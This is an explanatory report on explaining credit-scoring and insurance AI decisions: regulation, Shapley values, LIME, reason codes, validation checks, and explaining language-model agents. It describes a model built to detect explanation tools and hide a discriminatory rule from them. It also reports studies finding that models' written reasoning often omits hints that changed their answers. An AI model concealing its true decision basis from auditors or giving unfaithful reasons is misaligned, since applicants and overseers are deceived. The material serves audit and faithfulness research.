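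Rudin also disputes that firms need a complex model. When the inputs are meaningful facts such as income and missed payments, many different models tend to predict about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. Rudin's main example comes from criminal justice, where three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system whose workings are secret. Simple models also make clerical errors easier to catch, because a clerk can check five facts on a form but will probably miss a typing mistake among 130.

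Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

The first argument is weaker against boosted trees than against neural networks. TreeSHAP calculates each input's share of the score from the model itself, not from a simpler imitation of it, and the shares add up exactly to the difference between the score and that of the reference case. The shares can still mislead because they do not show how the inputs combined, but they are not wrong in the way Rudin describes.

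Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) make a stronger reply in *Unpacking the Black Box*. They argue that a regulator wants transparency to prevent particular harms, such as needless refusals or racial disparities, rather than for its own sake. They show mathematically that if the lender's aims are not too far from the regulator's and the best predictions require a complex model, forcing the lender to use a fully transparent model needlessly reduces accuracy. The regulator does better to allow the complex model and inspect it with tools designed to find the specific harm. Tools that summarise the model's average behaviour, as many explanation methods do, work less well. In their tests on consumer lending data, complex models with targeted checks worked better for both the lender and the regulator than simple transparent ones.

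This reply is persuasive for a regulator, who can examine thousands of decisions at once. It helps a single refused applicant much less, because a model can treat every group fairly on average and still have misjudged this person for a reason nobody can find. Rudin's milder proposal therefore remains attractive for lending. The lender would have to build only one extra model and compare it with the opaque one, and would learn what it gains by using the opaque model.

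### What supervisors ask when a firm approves a model

Banks make this choice under their model risk management, the rules by which a firm approves, tests, monitors and retires its models. Supervisors in the United States, the UK, Canada and Singapore all expect firms to take more care with riskier models, but differ in how directly they address explainability.

US banks followed SR 11-7 for 15 years. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued this guidance in 2011. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it called for staff who used a model to be able to question its assumptions when the results did not seem to make sense. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026 and mentions explainability only in passing. Under the new guidance, a bank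 can check a model's "conceptual soundness", meaning whether its design makes sense, by examining the theory behind it. Where that is impractical, the bank can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. The effort should depend on how complex the model is, how much business relies on it and what the bank uses it for.

SR 26-2 is also weaker than its predecessor appeared to be in practice. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it states that banks will face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply. Supervisors can still act if poor model management breaks a law or makes a bank unsafe. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinds several older documents, including a handbook that had given the clearest US statement of explainability as a matter of degree. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the handbook's test was whether a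 hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its specific use. Banks can sensibly keep applying that test, since Regulation B still requires accurate reasons for refusing credit.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agents, but the OCC addressed them in November in a framework for its examiners. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) takes its title from the term that a recent executive order substituted for "artificial intelligence". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors that a bank may consider when it classifies a use, along with the consequences of a decision, how easily the bank can reverse it and how much autonomy the system has. The framework creates no new requirements. Its guiding principle is that controls could increase with the potential consequences of failure rather than with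 technical sophistication (OCC, 2026). A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

The UK PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it defines explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, and treats a lack of explainability as a source of complexity. More complex models get a higher risk rating and closer scrutiny, so a bank can use an opaque model under SS1/23 but has to do more work to justify it.

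Canada's Guideline E-23 will apply to banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. Under the 2023 draft, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed, validators were expected to make sure that the people who rely on a model can understand it. In a 2023 report, Canada's supervisor and the Global Risk Institute named four things that determine how much explanation is appropriate: what needs explaining, to whom, how complex the model is and how much its use matters. A lender applying that test might need to give its validators a full technical account of a model, but give an applicant only two plain sentences.

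Singapore's guidelines are the newest. The country's central bank issued them on 7 October, and they take effect a year later, covering all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Firms must apply them in proportion to risk. The central bank's 2025 consultation draft included explainability among the controls that firms should scale to a system's impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that, under the final guidelines, firms remain accountable for AI that other companies supply. The central bank plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on AI agents, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial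 sector* (2026).

### A proposal to trade explainability for performance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it ironic that a model gets a high risk rating under these rules because nobody can explain it, and the rating then triggers demands for explanation that the model cannot meet. Applied strictly, the rules would exclude many neural networks from core processes, even where those networks would manage risk better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues therefore want supervisors to openly recognise the trade-off between explainability and risk management.

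The first proposed step is to make developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by comparing the two under a variety of substantially different conditions. The second would let a supervisor waive part of its explainability standard for a model that performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, if the model falls only slightly short of the standard and the use is not too risky. In return, the firm would test the model's stability often, sometimes with outside testers, and monitor its outputs. It might also need more human oversight and an automatic circuit breaker that stops the model in extreme conditions. If the use could seriously harm customers or the firm, the firm would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

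They are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, because a bank gains directly when its model underestimates risk. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of loan, or setting a higher "output floor". The floor in the international Basel III rules stops a bank's own models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its required capital, below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives £100 billion and the bank's models give £60 billion, the bank must use £72.5 billion. If the floor were 85%, for example, it would have to use £85 billion. A higher floor would still let the bank profit from a better model, but would limit the damage from an error that nobody could see.

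Nobody has said how much better "significantly better" is in the proposal, or how to measure a small gap in explainability. If a good additive model nearly matches boosted trees, few credit models would earn a waiver. Waivers would matter more for tasks with no good interpretable model, such as reading claims documents. Even with a banking supervisor's waiver, a lender would still have to give applicants the reasons that consumer law requires.

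Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also describe an option that needs no waiver. In 2025 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggested that insurers could use complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. An insurer might set premiums with an additive model and run a neural network alongside it. Where their predictions differ sharply, an analyst would check whether the additive model has missed a real pattern and, if so, add a curve for it.

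### How practitioners rank accuracy, compliance and understanding

*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) is a small interview study that indicates how people inside firms choose a model and decide how explainable it must be. It is based on interviews with 20 people, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes, between April and November 2025. Ten worked at five banks, and the others were mostly from AI vendors, consultancies and development banks. All had at least six months' experience with an AI system in finance. The interviewers asked them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to justify their ranking.

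Most participants in the study by Evite and colleagues treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system must meet before they would consider its other qualities. Ease of understanding came next, because it determined whether colleagues would use the system at all. Cost and speed usually mattered less, although speed became important when customers or staff were waiting. The study includes no tally of the rankings. A tally could have been misleading, because some participants ranked compliance low only because they took it for granted, so a low rank could mean either "unimportant" or "not negotiable".

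The reasons people gave are more informative than the order. One developer showed a business team charts of Shapley values for a credit model, but the team was used to regression coefficients and could not follow them. The developer had to sort the inputs by hand into simple types of relationship before the team would accept the model. Comparing models on accuracy leaves out this extra work. But the gains from complex models can also be large. The same developer said the bank expanded its credit-card base by 40% after it began using opaque models with unconventional data such as app logins, though Evite and colleagues could not check the figure.

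Two people at one bank overstated the rules when they told the interviewers that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority do not allow black-box models in decision-making. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate its capital for credit risk, and that the European Banking Authority has asked banks to avoid unnecessary complexity, which is not a ban. A bank could still choose its model because of such a mistaken belief. The study cannot show how common any of these views are, because its sample leans towards Europe, where the rules are stricter, and the interviewers found participants through their own contacts.

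### A procedure for choosing

A firm can make the choice in four steps, and should repeat them whenever it puts the model to a new use.

1. Start with the stakes. Write down the worst thing a wrong output could do and which explanations the firm will owe. If a mistake could cost someone a loan, insurance cover or access to their money, build a good interpretable model first and make every complex model compete with it. Keep the interpretable model if the gap is small. If the gap is large, try constrained trees before anything more opaque, and check that the firm can produce accurate reasons. For low-stakes work such as sorting incoming post, the firm can simply choose the most accurate model it can afford.
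2. Consider how easily the firm can reverse a mistake. A customer can often release a blocked card payment by confirming it on their phone, so a bank can tolerate a more opaque fraud model. A refused claim for urgent surgery may do permanent harm within days. There, a person should make any decision to refuse, and should be able to see and question the grounds for the system's recommendation.
3. Check how quickly the outcome takes effect. If a lender has minutes or hours, it can send borderline applications to an underwriter. If a bank has a tenth of a second, it has to set its safeguards beforehand, such as a cap on the payments the model can block without follow-up, and a simpler model that can take over if staff switch the main one off.
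4. Record the decision. The file should hold the accuracy of each candidate, the name of the person who accepted the loss of readability, and the result that would make the firm return to the simpler model. If later tests show that the complex model's advantage has gone, the firm no longer has a reason to put up with its opacity.

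## Producing and testing the reasons for a scored decision

Once a lender has chosen a model, it has to find the reasons for each refusal. A formula with three yes-or-no inputs is enough to show how lenders calculate these reasons, and why two careful lenders can arrive at different ones:

Score = 700 − 60u − 40d − 30ud + 20a

Here u is 1 if the applicant uses most of their credit limits, d is 1 if they recently missed a payment, and a is 1 if they have a long credit history. Otherwise each is 0. The term 30ud subtracts another 30 points when an applicant has both high credit use and a recent missed payment. An applicant with both and a short history scores 700 − 60 − 40 − 30 = 570, which is below the pass mark of 620, so the lender refuses the loan.

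### Dividing the lost points among the inputs

The lender first needs a reference customer, because a score is low only relative to another score. Suppose it picks a strong customer with low credit use, no missed payment and a long history, who scores 720. The applicant scores 150 points less. The short history accounts for 20 of those points, but credit use and the missed payment share the 30-point penalty, so it is unclear how to divide the other 130 between them.

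The lender can divide them with Shapley values, which the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a group's gains among its members. The lender replaces the strong customer's inputs with the applicant's one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes in the score for each input. In each order, the whole shared penalty is assigned to whichever of u and d changes later.

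| Order of changes | Credit use (u) | Missed payment (d) | Short history (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, d, a | −60 | −70 | −20 |
| u, a, d | −60 | −70 | −20 |
| a, u, d | −60 | −70 | −20 |
| d, u, a | −90 | −40 | −20 |
| d, a, u | −90 | −40 | −20 |
| a, d, u | −90 | −40 | −20 |
| Average | −75 | −55 | −20 |

The averages add up to exactly −150. For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

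$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all inputs, and S is a set of inputs that change before j does. v(S) is the score of an imaginary customer with the applicant's values for the inputs in S and the reference customer's values for the rest. The square bracket is therefore the effect of changing j after the inputs in S have changed. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. For credit use, S can be empty, {d}, {a} or {d, a}. In that order, the fractions are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the effects are −60, −90, −60 and −90, so the weighted sum is −75.

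Lower credit use would raise an applicant's score by 90 points, because it would also end the shared penalty. The applicant might take the −75 to mean a gain of only 75.

### How the reference customer changes the reasons

Suppose the lender instead compares the applicant with a borderline customer who scores 640 and also has high credit use and a short history, but has not missed a payment. The missed payment is the only difference, so its share is the whole −70 and the other shares are zero. The leading reason for the refusal has changed from credit use to the missed payment, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both calculations are correct, but the first explains why the applicant scored lower than a very good customer, and the second explains why they scored lower than a similar person who just passed.

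In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how often this happens. They simulated credit records, trained boosted trees on them and explained 2,000 refusals, sorting the inputs into six groups such as missed payments and revolving credit (mostly cards). They compared each refused applicant first with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, then with only the narrowly passing people whose records most resembled the applicant's. The leading reason changed for 32% of applicants. Because the data were simulated, they could also replace the trained model with the true risk formula, which changed the leading reason for only about 7%. In this test, the choice of reference group changed the leading reason far more often than the model's errors did.

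Their most extreme case was an applicant with a seriously overdue account who used 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. Applicants in the broad sample used just as much of their credit on average, so revolving credit did not count against this applicant, and the overdue account was the leading reason. The similar applicants had also all missed payments, but they used only 27% of their limits. In the comparison with them, revolving credit accounted for about 65% of the gap.

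The same applicant had a credit account more than 24 years old, yet the age of the credit file was the second-largest reason for the refusal when the applicant was compared with the broad sample. Sudjianto and Burakov had built the simulation so that a young file lowered the risk of people with high credit use. A letter that gave "length of credit history" as a reason would have accurately reflected the model but baffled the applicant. Lenders should look for such results before launching a model, because they often point to a relationship in it that staff would not want to defend.

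The official commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to compare an applicant with people at or slightly above the pass mark, or with all applicants. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a comparison close to the pass mark, because a refusal letter has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. The paper examines a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo had proposed. The procedure allows a comparison close to the pass mark, but its published example uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every input, which is closer to a strong applicant than to one near the pass mark.

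Comparing the applicant with only one borderline customer can leave a reason out of the letter, however. The comparison with the customer who scored 640 leaves out credit use, even though lower credit use would have got the applicant the loan. Another borderline customer might have a missed payment, low credit use and a short history, and score 660. Compared with this customer, the applicant lost all 90 points through credit use. If the lender averages the two comparisons, credit use gets −45 and the missed payment gets −35, so both appear in the letter. Averaging over a group of people who just passed is therefore safer than relying on one of them.

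Dividing a shared effect can also leave an important reason out of the letter. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a model that adds 4 units of risk only when a short credit history and high credit use occur together. Missed payments independently add 3 units, and recent loan applications add 2.5. The Shapley method gives credit history and credit use 2 units each, so a letter with two reasons lists missed payments and loan applications. Correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove 4 units, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the credit agency had recorded that figure wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

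### What would have changed the outcome

Counterfactual explanations avoid this problem because they do not divide shared effects. The lender changes an input, runs the model again and compares the new score with the pass mark. With low credit use, the applicant would have scored 660 and passed. Without the missed payment, they would have scored 640 and also passed. A long history alone would have raised the score only to 590, which is below the pass mark. The lender can therefore tell the applicant that either low credit use or no missed payment would have been enough.

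Testing one change at a time can miss a reason too. Suppose another lender takes off 100 points if an applicant has either a bankruptcy or a court judgment. If an applicant has both, removing just one wouldn't raise the score, so the test would identify neither as a cause. The lender also has to test pairs of changes, and sometimes larger groups. With 300 inputs there are 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three, and most inputs have more than two possible values. The software therefore usually needs a search method that looks for the smallest sufficient change instead of testing every combination.

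The software can find changes that are useless as advice, such as acquiring a ten-year credit history within a few months. The applicant cannot undo a genuine missed payment, but they can ask the credit agency to correct a false one. A good letter therefore separates changes the applicant could make, such as reducing card balances, from facts they should check for errors. It also should not promise a loan, because the applicant might pay off the cards with a personal loan, which would raise a different debt, and the lender might change its model or pass mark before they reapply.

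Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, asked software companies to find a realistic route to approval within 12 months for 3,000 refused applicants. FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, ran the evaluation jointly with researchers at Stanford University. Some companies tried out changes, starting with the most important inputs. Others used automated searches, or looked for a group of approved borrowers whom the applicant could plausibly come to resemble. For complex models, a few changes often reversed the refusal only if they were impractically large, partly because each of several hundred inputs has only a small effect. Changing groups of related inputs together offered a more plausible route. A person who pays off a card changes their balance, their credit use and several averages at once, so a lender that tests only one of these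 inputs will underestimate the benefit.

### Turning the results into reason codes

To write a refusal letter, the lender has to turn numbers into reason codes. It first sorts the model's inputs into groups an applicant would recognise, such as "use of existing credit" for card balances, limits and the ratio between them. It calculates each group's share of the gap between the applicant and the reference group, discards the groups that helped the applicant, and ranks the rest. It then picks a phrase for each of the top groups, usually up to four. With the strong customer as the reference, the letter would list high use of existing credit, a recent missed payment and a short credit history.

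The lender should calculate the group's share directly, by changing all the group's inputs together. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that adding up the inputs' separate Shapley values does not generally give the same number. Direct calculation also avoids creating impossible customers, such as one with a £5,000 balance, a £10,000 limit and credit use of 10%. But the group's share does not show which phrase to use in the letter to the applicant. If the cards group lowered the score, the cause could be a high balance or a low limit, and someone with a £300 balance on a £400 limit would be puzzled by a letter about excessive debt. The software has to check the applicant's own figures before it selects the phrase.

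Much of the detail is lost at this stage. Blattner and colleagues ask how much information remains when a lender compresses 100, 1,000 or 10,000 inputs into four codes. Their evaluation did not test this step because the data provider had concealed the names of some inputs. Evite and colleagues report that financial firms are experimenting with language models that turn Shapley values into sentences for staff, but warn that these sentences can be plausible without being faithful to the model. For refusal letters, a fixed phrase for each code is safer. A firm that prefers generated text can use software to check that the letter mentions every selected factor and no others.

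The lender can do most of this work before anyone applies. It can choose the reference group, define the groups of inputs, write the phrases and list which facts a person can change within a year. In the three-input example it could write every letter in advance, because only two of the eight possible kinds of applicant fail. A real model has too many combinations for that, but calculating the shares of six groups against 50 reference customers takes only a few milliseconds. A search for counterfactuals can take longer, but an online lender usually has time for it. The lender cannot establish in advance whether the applicant's data are correct, because that depends on the applicant's reply.

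The finished codes describe the score, not the causes of default. In the simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, revolving credit accounted for a gap of 0.42 units between refused applicants and those who had just passed, enough to raise the odds of default by about half. But once the rest of an applicant's record was known, the card data added only 0.19 units, which raises the odds by about a fifth. Missed payments and recent loan applications already show much of the financial stress that high card use reveals. A refusal letter should therefore avoid claims such as "your card use makes you likely to default".

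### When explanation methods disagree

LIME, a popular alternative to Shapley values, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on them and fits a simple additive formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. If the weighting means that each of the three inputs keeps the applicant's value in 80% of cases, the formula deducts 84 points for high credit use and 64 for the missed payment. At 50%, it deducts 75 and 55, which happen to match the Shapley values calculated with the strong customer as the reference. Whoever sets the weighting therefore influences the explanation, much as the choice of reference customer influences Shapley values. A lender using LIME would list credit use first, while a lender using Shapley values with the 640-point customer as the reference would not list it at all.

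In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 84% of whom had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. They used the interviews to develop measures of disagreement, such as whether two explanation methods select the same top inputs, rank them in the same order and agree on whether each one raised or lowered the score. They then compared six methods on tabular, text and image data and found that they often disagreed. The data scientists had no established way to decide which explanation to trust.

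*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with developers controlling how much disagreement remains. A lender would then face fewer conflicting explanations of the same decision. But two methods can agree and both be misleading, so agreement alone is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

Better evidence comes from tests of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output, but these tests can also conflict. Shanklin and colleagues show that three standard measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, the lender that deducts 100 points for a bankruptcy or a court judgment might also deduct 30 for a short history. An applicant has all three, and one explanation cites the bankruptcy while another cites the short history. If the test removes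 the cited factor, the second explanation scores higher, because removing the short history gains 30 points and removing the bankruptcy gains none, since the court judgment still triggers the deduction. If the test keeps only the cited factor, the first explanation scores higher, because the bankruptcy alone leads to a 100-point deduction.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a firm should choose the test that fits the purpose of the explanation. To advise an applicant on how to qualify next time, the lender should test what happens when a factor improves. To find out whether the applicant had a serious problem on their record, it should test what the factor does by itself. A lender can learn very little from a supplier's high "faithfulness score" unless the supplier names the test.

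### How explanation tools did on credit models

The evaluation by Blattner and colleagues is the most relevant test for lenders, because it used commercial tools and real credit records of US consumers from 2009 to 2017. The models ranged from a logistic regression to boosted trees and a neural network with hundreds of inputs. Nine tools, five from companies and four open-source, each selected four inputs as the reasons for refusing each of 3,000 applicants. Six used Shapley values and three used LIME.

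Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers devised two indirect tests. In the matching test, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values for the four selected inputs. If the model had accepted that person, something else must have caused the refusal. In the improvement test, they changed the four inputs in the applicant's favour and checked how far the predicted risk fell. They also ran both tests on four inputs chosen at random. The table shows the average results for the complex models.

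| Result | Tools ranking by signed Shapley values | LIME tools | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching applicants whom the model accepted | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Refused applicants who passed after the improvement | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Inputs in common when two tools explain the same refusal | 1.8 of 4 | 0.3 of 4 | Not reported |

The best tools clearly beat chance on these models, while LIME did little better than chance. LIME did much better on the logistic regression, where improving the four inputs it picked reduced the predicted risk by more than improving those the Shapley tools picked. A lender should therefore not assume that a tool that worked on its old scorecard will work on its new model.

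The Shapley tools differed in a small programming choice that had a large effect. Four of them selected the inputs that most raised the applicant's risk. The other two selected the inputs with the largest effects in either direction, so they could give a long credit history as a reason for refusing an applicant even though it had helped them. For the worse of these two tools, the model had accepted 24% of the matching applicants, compared with at most 6% for any of the other four.

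Improving even the best four inputs rarely reversed a refusal. The two tests gave such different results because the inputs in credit data are closely related. Someone who matches the applicant on four important inputs probably resembles them on many others, so the model refuses that person too. But when the researchers improved only those four inputs, the rest of the record stayed bad. The selected inputs can therefore fairly describe why the model refused someone and still be poor advice on how to get accepted.

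Blattner and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between good tools to fine distinctions between inputs, such as one tool picking 30-day arrears and another 60-day arrears, but their figures only partly support this. When they sorted the inputs into 14 broader categories, the overlap between the signed Shapley tools rose from 1.8 to 2.25 out of 4. It reached 3.1 when they used just four types of loan product, but with so few categories even poor tools will often agree by chance. Two good tools may therefore still produce different reasons for the same applicant's letter.

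Reasons also depend on which model the lender uses. When the signed Shapley tools explained the same refusals under different models, the reasons never overlapped by more than 30%. Two models can reach similar scores in different ways, so this is not necessarily an error. But a lender that retrains its model should expect some applicants to get new reasons even if their circumstances have not changed.

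### Deliberate manipulation and mathematical limits

A firm can also design a model so that explanation tools give false reasons for its decisions. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) exploits the fact that these tools test a model on made-up records, which often combine facts that no real person would have, such as an age of 19 and a 25-year credit history. A detector trained to recognize the artificial records lets the model apply a harmless rule to them and a discriminatory rule to real people. In a test on a standard set of 1,000 German credit records, the discriminatory rule used only the applicant's sex, and the harmless rule used the size of the repayments relative to income. LIME usually reported the harmless input as the main reason. The method worked less well against estimates of Shapley values, but it often hid the discrimination there too.

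This matters most for bought models, which a lender can test only from outside. The lender can reduce the risk by comparing outcomes for real applicants who differ mainly in the suspect characteristic, since the hidden rule does harm only if it applies to real people. A lender can also mislead people without hidden code. In the three-input example, it could choose a reference customer that keeps an embarrassing reason out of the letter. Model validators should therefore make the lender fix its reference group in advance and record any later change.

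Honest explanations also have limits. Some methods, including Shapley values, divide the difference between a model's output and a reference output among the inputs. People often use these shares to infer what would happen if an input changed slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, this inference can be no better than random guessing.

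An input's share of the gap between an applicant's score and a reference customer's score does not show how changing that input would affect the applicant's score. Suppose a model uses only income, and scores an applicant earning £30,000 at 580 and a reference customer earning £50,000 at 640. Income's share is −60 however the model scores the incomes in between. If the model adds three points for each extra £1,000, a £2,000 pay rise would raise the applicant's score by six points. If the score instead drops to 560 at £32,000 and rises only after that, the same pay rise would lower it by 20 points.

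Shapley values are still useful for refusal letters despite the theorem, because they correctly divide the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score. But the theorem means that a lender should not base advice on them. To find out whether a £2,000 pay rise would help, the lender can run the model with an income of £32,000. Boosted trees with a constraint on income rule out such a dip.

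### Whether explanations help the people who receive them

An explanation can pass every technical test and still not help the applicant. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested this for the FCA in a randomised experiment with 8,860 UK adults. Each participant judged five invented credit decisions made by a simple algorithm and earned money for correct answers. Two decisions were right and three were wrongful refusals. Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation, assigned at random.

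One group saw all the data available to the algorithm, with its source and the average for past applicants. Another saw only the factors the algorithm used, how important each was, and whether it raised or lowered the chance of approval. A third group saw a combination of the two, and a fourth saw the combination plus the exact decision rule.

People who saw all the data but no explanation of how the algorithm used it did best, judging 82% of the decisions correctly. Seeing the factors instead reduced this share by 3 percentage points, seeing the combination by 4, and seeing the combination with the rule by 7.

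The effect depended on what had gone wrong. In one case, the algorithm had wrongly recorded a debt collection against the applicant. More than 90% of every group spotted this, and an explanation of the factors helped by 2 points. In another case, the algorithm had refused an applicant without taking their £280,000 income into account. Of those who saw all the data, 51% challenged the refusal, compared with about 31% of those who saw the rule. The researchers suggest that people who see a rule may check whether the algorithm followed it instead of asking whether the rule makes sense. The extra information may also have made the mistake harder to notice.

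People did not realise that the explanations had made their judgement worse. Those who were told more about how the algorithm worked were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to feel confident challenging a decision, and 12 to 16 points more likely to think they had enough information. A lender that asks customers whether they liked its letter could therefore choose the least useful version.

All four groups in the experiment received some explanation, so the results cannot show whether an explanation is better than none. People who have just been refused a loan may also read more carefully than the participants, who judged invented cases. The researchers used their own simplified model of missed payments to decide which refusals were wrong. Still, the results suggest that a refusal letter should show the applicant's data next to each reason. "Missed payment of £45 to a phone company in March"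 helps an applicant much more than "recent missed payment", because the applicant can check it against a bank statement.

### Checks to run before relying on a method

A lender can test an explanation method on past applications before it sends any letters. The table lists useful checks, most of which require only the ability to run the model.

| Check | How to run it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
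| Known answer | Apply the method to a formula simple enough to work out by hand, like the one with three inputs | It does not return −75, −55 and −20 for the strong customer |
| Planted cause | Train a test model that refuses people for one known reason, such as their postcode | The method does not rank that reason first |
| Matching applicants | Find real applicants with the same values for the selected factors | The model accepted nearly as many of them as when the factors are random |
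| Improved factors | Improve the selected factors and run the model again | Risk falls no further than when the lender improves random or closely related factors |
| Stability | Repeat the calculation, then change the applicant's income by £1 and repeat it again | The leading reason changes for many applicants |
| Reference group | Recalculate the reasons with another group that the lender could defend | The leading reason changes for many applicants |
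| Letters | Plant errors in sample letters and ask members of the public to find them | Readers feel confident but miss the errors |

The planted cause fills the main gap in the evaluation by Blattner and colleagues, because the lender knows the true reason and can count how often the method finds it. The test model should be as complex as the real one, because LIME's results show that success on a simple model is little evidence of success on a complex one. The lender should repeat the checks whenever it retrains the model or changes the reference group, and keep the results with the model's other test records.

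Even if the method works perfectly, the leading reason for some refusals will depend on which defensible reference group the lender uses. The lender can then give more than one leading reason, because a refusal letter has room for about four. For the applicant with 570 points, the lender can list both high credit use and the missed payment, and add that a change in either would have been enough for approval.

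## Explaining what a language model or agent did

A lender has a list of its credit model's inputs, so it can change one and run the model again. An agent's inputs are harder to list, because the agent reads letters and notes and chooses which documents to look up. Suppose a travel insurer refuses a customer's £1,200 claim for a laptop stolen from a locked hire car, and the customer complains. The insurer's agent reads the complaint file, looks up the policy and recommends rejecting the complaint. Its stated reason is that clause 4.2 covers theft from a locked car only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and the police report puts the theft at 10 p.m. A complaint handler then makes the decision, so the agent works at what Mills calls the consultant level.

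The recommendation looks sound, but the customer parked at 6 p.m. and discovered the theft at 10 p.m., so the thief may have broken in while the cover still applied. The file also contains the original refusal and a claims manager's note calling the customer "a serial claimant". The handler needs to know whether clause 4.2 or the manager's note led to the recommendation. The table compares the available evidence.

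| Source of explanation | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own account, given afterwards | That the model can produce reasons for the recommendation | That those reasons led to it |
| Written reasoning before the answer | That the model produced this text on the way to its answer | That nothing else influenced the answer |
| Cited documents | That the source exists and, after a check, that it supports the statement | That the model relied on it |
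| Measurements of internal activity | That the network held certain information, or that altering a signal inside it changes the answer | The complete chain of causes |

### Asking the model afterwards

If the handler asks the agent why it recommended rejection, the answer may not match what produced the recommendation. In a new session, the language model has no record of its earlier calculation. It generates plausible reasons using only the text it receives, such as the file and the recommendation, much as a new employee could write reasons for a colleague's decision. In the original session it can also draw on the earlier conversation, but its answer is still new text.

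The insurer can test how reliable these accounts are by giving the model the same file with the opposite recommendation, to accept the complaint, and asking for the reasons. If the model produces an equally convincing case for a recommendation it never made, its reasons for rejecting the complaint are weak evidence of what caused that recommendation. The handler may still find them useful as arguments to check. For simpler facts, such as which version of the policy the agent opened, the log is a better source than the model.

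### Whether written reasoning reveals what influenced the answer

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps seem to be better evidence of how the model reached its answer than an explanation written afterward, because the answer partly depends on them. But they can leave out other things that affected the answer.

In 2025, Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions to test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. The researchers asked each question twice, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included an expert's supposed opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's data. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases,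 and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily more faithful. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the study and repeats its design with more models.

Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found higher rates. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time on average, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently better. The higher rates do not show that models have improved since 2025, because DeepSeek-R1, which was also tested in 2025, scored 74.8% in the new test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The results also depend on how acknowledgement is judged, as a second method that relied partly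 on keywords gave an average of 82.6%.

The differences between hints are more useful to the insurer than the averages. The reasoning mentioned hints least often when they told the model it had previously given the same answer (35.5%), followed by hints that cited an expert's opinion (53.9%). In a complaint file, the original refusal resembles the hint about a previous answer, and the claims manager's note resembles the expert's opinion. If the 53.9% rate applied to such notes, about 46 out of 100 recommendations that a note had changed would come with reasoning that did not mention the note. The true rate for complaint files could be quite different, since the tests used exam questions.

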